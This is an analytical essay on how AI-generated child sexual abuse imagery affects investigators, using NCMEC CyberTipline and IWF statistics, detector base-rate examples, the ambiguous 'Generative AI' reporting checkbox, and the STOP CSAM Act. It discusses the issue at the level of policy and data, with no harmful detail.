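
Even if synthetic images never made a viewer more dangerous, they could take up time that investigators need for finding real children. They can add files that someone has to review, make it unclear whether a pictured child exists, or hide clues that would help find a real child. The burden depends on the kind of image. Many crude fakes would mostly add to the reviewing, while a few carefully altered photographs could lead to long, difficult searches.

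The extra reviewing falls first on NCMEC, whose analysts check each new image or video at least three times before adding its hash to their list. So even an obviously AI-generated image needs at least three reviews to get on the list.

When investigators can't tell whether a child exists, they can lose much more time than a few reviews would take. ABC News' *AI-generated child sexual abuse images are spreading* reported in 2024 that law enforcement officials worried about investigators wasting time on children who don't exist. The officials were describing what might happen and gave no count of such searches.

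When a photograph has been altered, investigators have a real child to find, and a generated background could presumably add false clues as well as erase real ones. The offender may be harder to find too. *Traces of Abuse* (Wyss and Overdorf, 2026) points out that this kind of abuse used to require access to someone's intimate pictures, but an offender can now start from any photograph on social media. Police can no longer narrow down the suspects by asking who had the original. This position paper reasons from four general scenarios, so it doesn't measure how many investigations this affects.

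### What people told the Stanford researchers

Shelby Grossman and Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford interviewed 52 people, including police officers, platform staff, educators, legislators and victims. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, dates the interviews to between mid-2024 and early 2025. According to Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, mainstream platforms report the CSAM they find without systematically checking whether it is AI-generated, which leaves that job to NCMEC and the police. But frontline platform staff believed that little of the material on their services was AI-generated, so this new task was probably not very large at the time.

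Pfefferkorn writes in Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* that most respondents thought the AI-generated CSAM they saw still had obvious signs of being synthetic. But they could only describe the fakes they recognized, and a convincing one would have passed as a photograph. Image generators have also improved a lot since early 2025. One platform employee said that even with significant effort it was extremely difficult to tell whether an AI-generated image was entirely synthetic or based on a real child's likeness.

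### Sorting real images from synthetic ones

Software that detects AI images could help, but how much depends on how common synthetic images are. Suppose investigators have 10,000 new files, of which 500 are fully synthetic and 9,500 show real children. A detector catches 90% of the synthetic files and wrongly flags 2% of the real ones. It sets aside 640 files, and 190 of them, almost 30%, show real children. The share is this high even though the detector is fairly accurate, because there are 19 times as many real files as synthetic ones.

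If half of the 10,000 files were synthetic, the same detector would set aside 4,600 files, and only 100 of them would show real children.

| | 500 of 10,000 synthetic | 5,000 of 10,000 synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic files set aside | 450 | 4,500 |
| Real files set aside | 190 | 100 |
| Share of the set-aside pile that is real | 30% | 2% |
| Synthetic files left in the queue | 50 | 500 |

The detector has a 2% chance of wrongly setting aside any given real file in both cases. It sets aside fewer real files in the half-synthetic queue only because that queue contains fewer of them.

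When the detector misses a synthetic file, an investigator may lose hours or days looking for a child who doesn't exist, but when it flags a real file as synthetic and nobody looks again, a child may go on being abused. If each synthetic file would otherwise have led to a search, investigators with the queue of 500 synthetic files would avoid 450 fruitless searches but neglect 190 real files, or about 2.4 searches avoided per real file neglected. Hardly anyone would accept that trade. In the half-synthetic queue they would avoid 45 searches per real file neglected, which is a much harder choice because they could use the time to find other children.

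Investigators could instead check flagged files last. With 500 synthetic files, a reviewer would find a real child in about every third flagged file. With 5,000, the reviewer would open about 46 files for each real one and would probably be more likely to miss it. Portnoff's haystack comparison fits the second case much better than the first.

The example leaves out partly synthetic material. If someone has used AI to alter a photograph of a real child, a detector can correctly flag the use of AI, but investigators will still need to find the child. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) describes working out whether a real, identifiable person appears in an image as an open technical problem, though it discusses this mainly for intimate images of adults. In one study it describes, software matched synthetic faces to real faces in the training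 data, but human reviewers found that some of the matches were false.

### From 1.5 million reports to 400,000

The CyberTipline seems to be far from the half-synthetic case, although its headline numbers have at times made it look closer. NCMEC counted 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gave a first figure for 2025 of more than 1.5 million, over 300 times the 2023 number.

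Most of these reports came from Amazon, which scanned images and videos from the public web before training its AI models on them and filed 1,098,047 reports. Its staff later reviewed the matches and confirmed 4,376 as CSAM, and the company retracted the other 1,093,671. Amazon had deliberately set the scan to flag too much rather than too little. It told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material.

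The reports were still a burden. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn calculates that Amazon's AI division filed an average of over 2,000 reports a day in the first half of 2025, up from 84 a day in 2024. NCMEC told her that these reports didn't include the file or even its hash. If none of them included a location either, they would make up roughly half of the 2025 industry reports that NCMEC couldn't trace to a jurisdiction. Such reports stall at NCMEC, so most of the work probably fell on its own staff.

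AI development added to investigators' workload, mainly because a company was trying to keep abuse images out of its models, as Portnoff's guidance asks developers to do. This increase should not be counted as a harm of AI-generated CSAM.

NCMEC now gives a 2025 figure of more than 400,000 reports, which it divides as follows:

- more than 12,000 reports of CSAM that companies found in training data
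- more than 7,000 of users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM
- more than 30,000 of users trying to generate it by uploading a file and adding a text prompt
- more than 145,000 of users engaging with or altering a CSAM file with AI, with no text prompt included
- more than 3,000 of other AI-related exploitation, such as through chat
- more than 200,000 that indicated some link to AI but gave too little information to tell what it was

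In March, NCMEC had put the unclear reports at 133,000, and its categories added up to about 70,000 fewer than the total. The higher number seems to account for the difference.

Only the 7,000 reports clearly concern users who had or made AI-generated CSAM, about 0.03% of the 21.3 million reports NCMEC received in 2025. NCMEC prefers a figure of 182,000, just under 1% of the total, which also includes the attempts and the altered files. All 400,000 reports would be about 2%. About four fifths of the 182,000 are reports of people using AI on existing CSAM files. These cases can be very serious for the survivor, but the file that reaches NCMEC may be an old one that hash matching recognizes, which would take little extra time to sort.

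That is still six times the 2024 number, and some of the increase is probably real. But AI's role is unknown in about half of the reports, so nobody can say how much of the increase comes from new images. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) reports that Childlight, a child safety institute, calculated a rise of more than 8,400% since 2023 from the same data. Childlight warned that reporting practices can make the figures look like a surge in AI-generated CSAM.

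### Who labels the files

Counting files avoids some of these problems, because one report can contain many files or none. NCMEC staff labeled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025. That three-year total equals about a quarter of one percent of the 61.8 million files that companies sent NCMEC in 2025 alone.

This comparison probably makes the AI share look too small, since analysts can't label files they never examine. They labeled 14.6 million files of all kinds in 2025. Even if they had found all 158,000 AI files that year, the share would be only 1.1%. Fakes good enough to pass as photographs would add to it, but these figures don't show how many there are. At a share of 1%, the detector in the invented example would set aside 288 of every 10,000 files, and 198 of them would show real children. Ignoring those 288 files would be reckless,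 so for now investigators can't save much time by setting aside whatever a detector flags.

Companies marked just over 11,000 files as AI-generated in the same three years, about one for every 14 that NCMEC's staff labeled. The CyberTipline form has had a box for this since October 2023, but most of the form is optional. According to Techdirt, platforms have several reasons to leave the box blank. Checking takes time, and it makes moderators look longer at disturbing material, which respondents said tends to be more extreme when it is AI-generated. Platforms also fear mislabeling a picture of a real child, as happened with 190 files in the invented example.

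A company does better to leave a file unlabeled than to guess wrong, but NCMEC and the police then have to work out whether it is AI-generated. In early 2024, Pfefferkorn predicted that platforms would report all AI-generated CSAM and so overload the reporting system. The prediction seems right about platforms' behavior, since one employee told the Stanford researchers that companies report everything for fear of missing something. But the volume of AI-generated material has so far been much smaller than the prediction implied.

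### One checkbox for everything

Part of the confusion over the 2025 figures comes from the form, which has a single checkbox labeled "Generative AI." Pfefferkorn wrote to NCMEC about it in January 2026, after Bloomberg explained Amazon's reports. According to NCMEC's documentation, the box means a file is believed to contain AI-generated content. But companies also tick it for known CSAM in training data, for text prompts that ask for CSAM, and for attempts to upload an old abuse image to an AI service.

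Pfefferkorn objected that this had misled the public for six months. In July 2025 The New York Times had reported 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of the year, under the headline that AI-generated abuse images were flooding the internet. Amazon had filed 380,000 of them, so at least 78% involved no AI-generated CSAM. OpenAI had filed another 75,000, leaving about 30,000 from everyone else. Supporters of a Senate bill on AI training data cited the Times article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate. Pfefferkorn argued that NCMEC had known for about a year that the box was ambiguous, and that it should correct the public record and redesign the form.

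NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of a multi-year project to make reporting clearer and more detailed. It also said that companies decide almost entirely for themselves what to report, so no reporting form can be more useful than the information they enter. NCMEC had learned only the week before that many of Amazon's matches were false.

NCMEC is right that a better form can't make a company fill it in. But Amazon's reports were presumably automated, and a separate box for material found in training data would have needed setting only once. That would have prevented most of the misunderstanding, though not the false matches. It is harder to explain why nobody cleared this up sooner, given that Amazon has a seat on NCMEC's board. (Amazon has since given NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed CSAM, and NCMEC says that the company's reports improved in early 2026.)

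The STOP CSAM Act, a bill reintroduced in Congress in 2025, would make labeling compulsory. Platforms that knowingly left out the information when it was reasonably available could face penalties of up to $250,000. Pfefferkorn objects in Techdirt that the bill covers almost any edit made with software. The same label could then describe both a photograph of a child in danger that someone had turned black and white and a picture of a child who doesn't exist, so investigators would learn very little from it. Childlight's proposal to separate fully synthetic images, altered images of identifiable children and mixtures of the two seems much more useful, though platforms can't always tell which is which.

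### Whether investigators are overwhelmed

NCJA's *Tip Line Overwhelmed by AI-Generated Child Abuse Material*, a 2024 summary of an earlier Stanford study, said that a surge in AI-generated CSAM was overwhelming authorities. NCMEC counted only 67,000 AI-related reports that year, so AI can't have been the main problem. The study itself found many other problems, including incomplete reports from platforms and NCMEC technology that made sorting them harder than it needed to be. In *Stanford Internet Observatory’s CyberTipline Report*, a Stanford Law School podcast about the findings, one speaker describes two reports that gave police no indication of which to prioritize.

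Even a small number of AI images could do harm if they end up among the most urgent reports. NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports in 2025 because they were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger. A convincing fake among them could take investigators away from a child who needs help that day, while thousands of crude fakes in other reports might take up very little of their time. The published totals count reports and files, not investigators' hours, so they don't show how often this happens.

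The growth is easier to see in the UK, where IWF analysts assess each image themselves. They found 6,310 AI-generated images that met the legal definition of CSAM in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). The commonly quoted 40% increase compares six months with twelve; the annual rate has nearly tripled. The count covers only still images and depends partly on where analysts look.

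IWF's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic AI images and videos in 2025 and calls this a relatively small proportion of its reports. CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* (2026) puts the number of reports containing CSAM that year at over 300,000, and one report can cover many images. Percentages can mislead here. Mai and colleagues cite an IWF finding that AI-generated abuse videos rose by 26,385% between 2024 and 2025, but if the 8,029 files include all of the 2025 videos, the rise started from about 30 videos at most.

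Still, a small share can grow quickly. If 1% of the files NCMEC reviews are synthetic, and this material grows at IWF's recent pace while everything else stays the same, half of the files would be synthetic in between four and five years. This is a very rough estimate, since it applies a British growth rate to an American share and assumes the pace continues.
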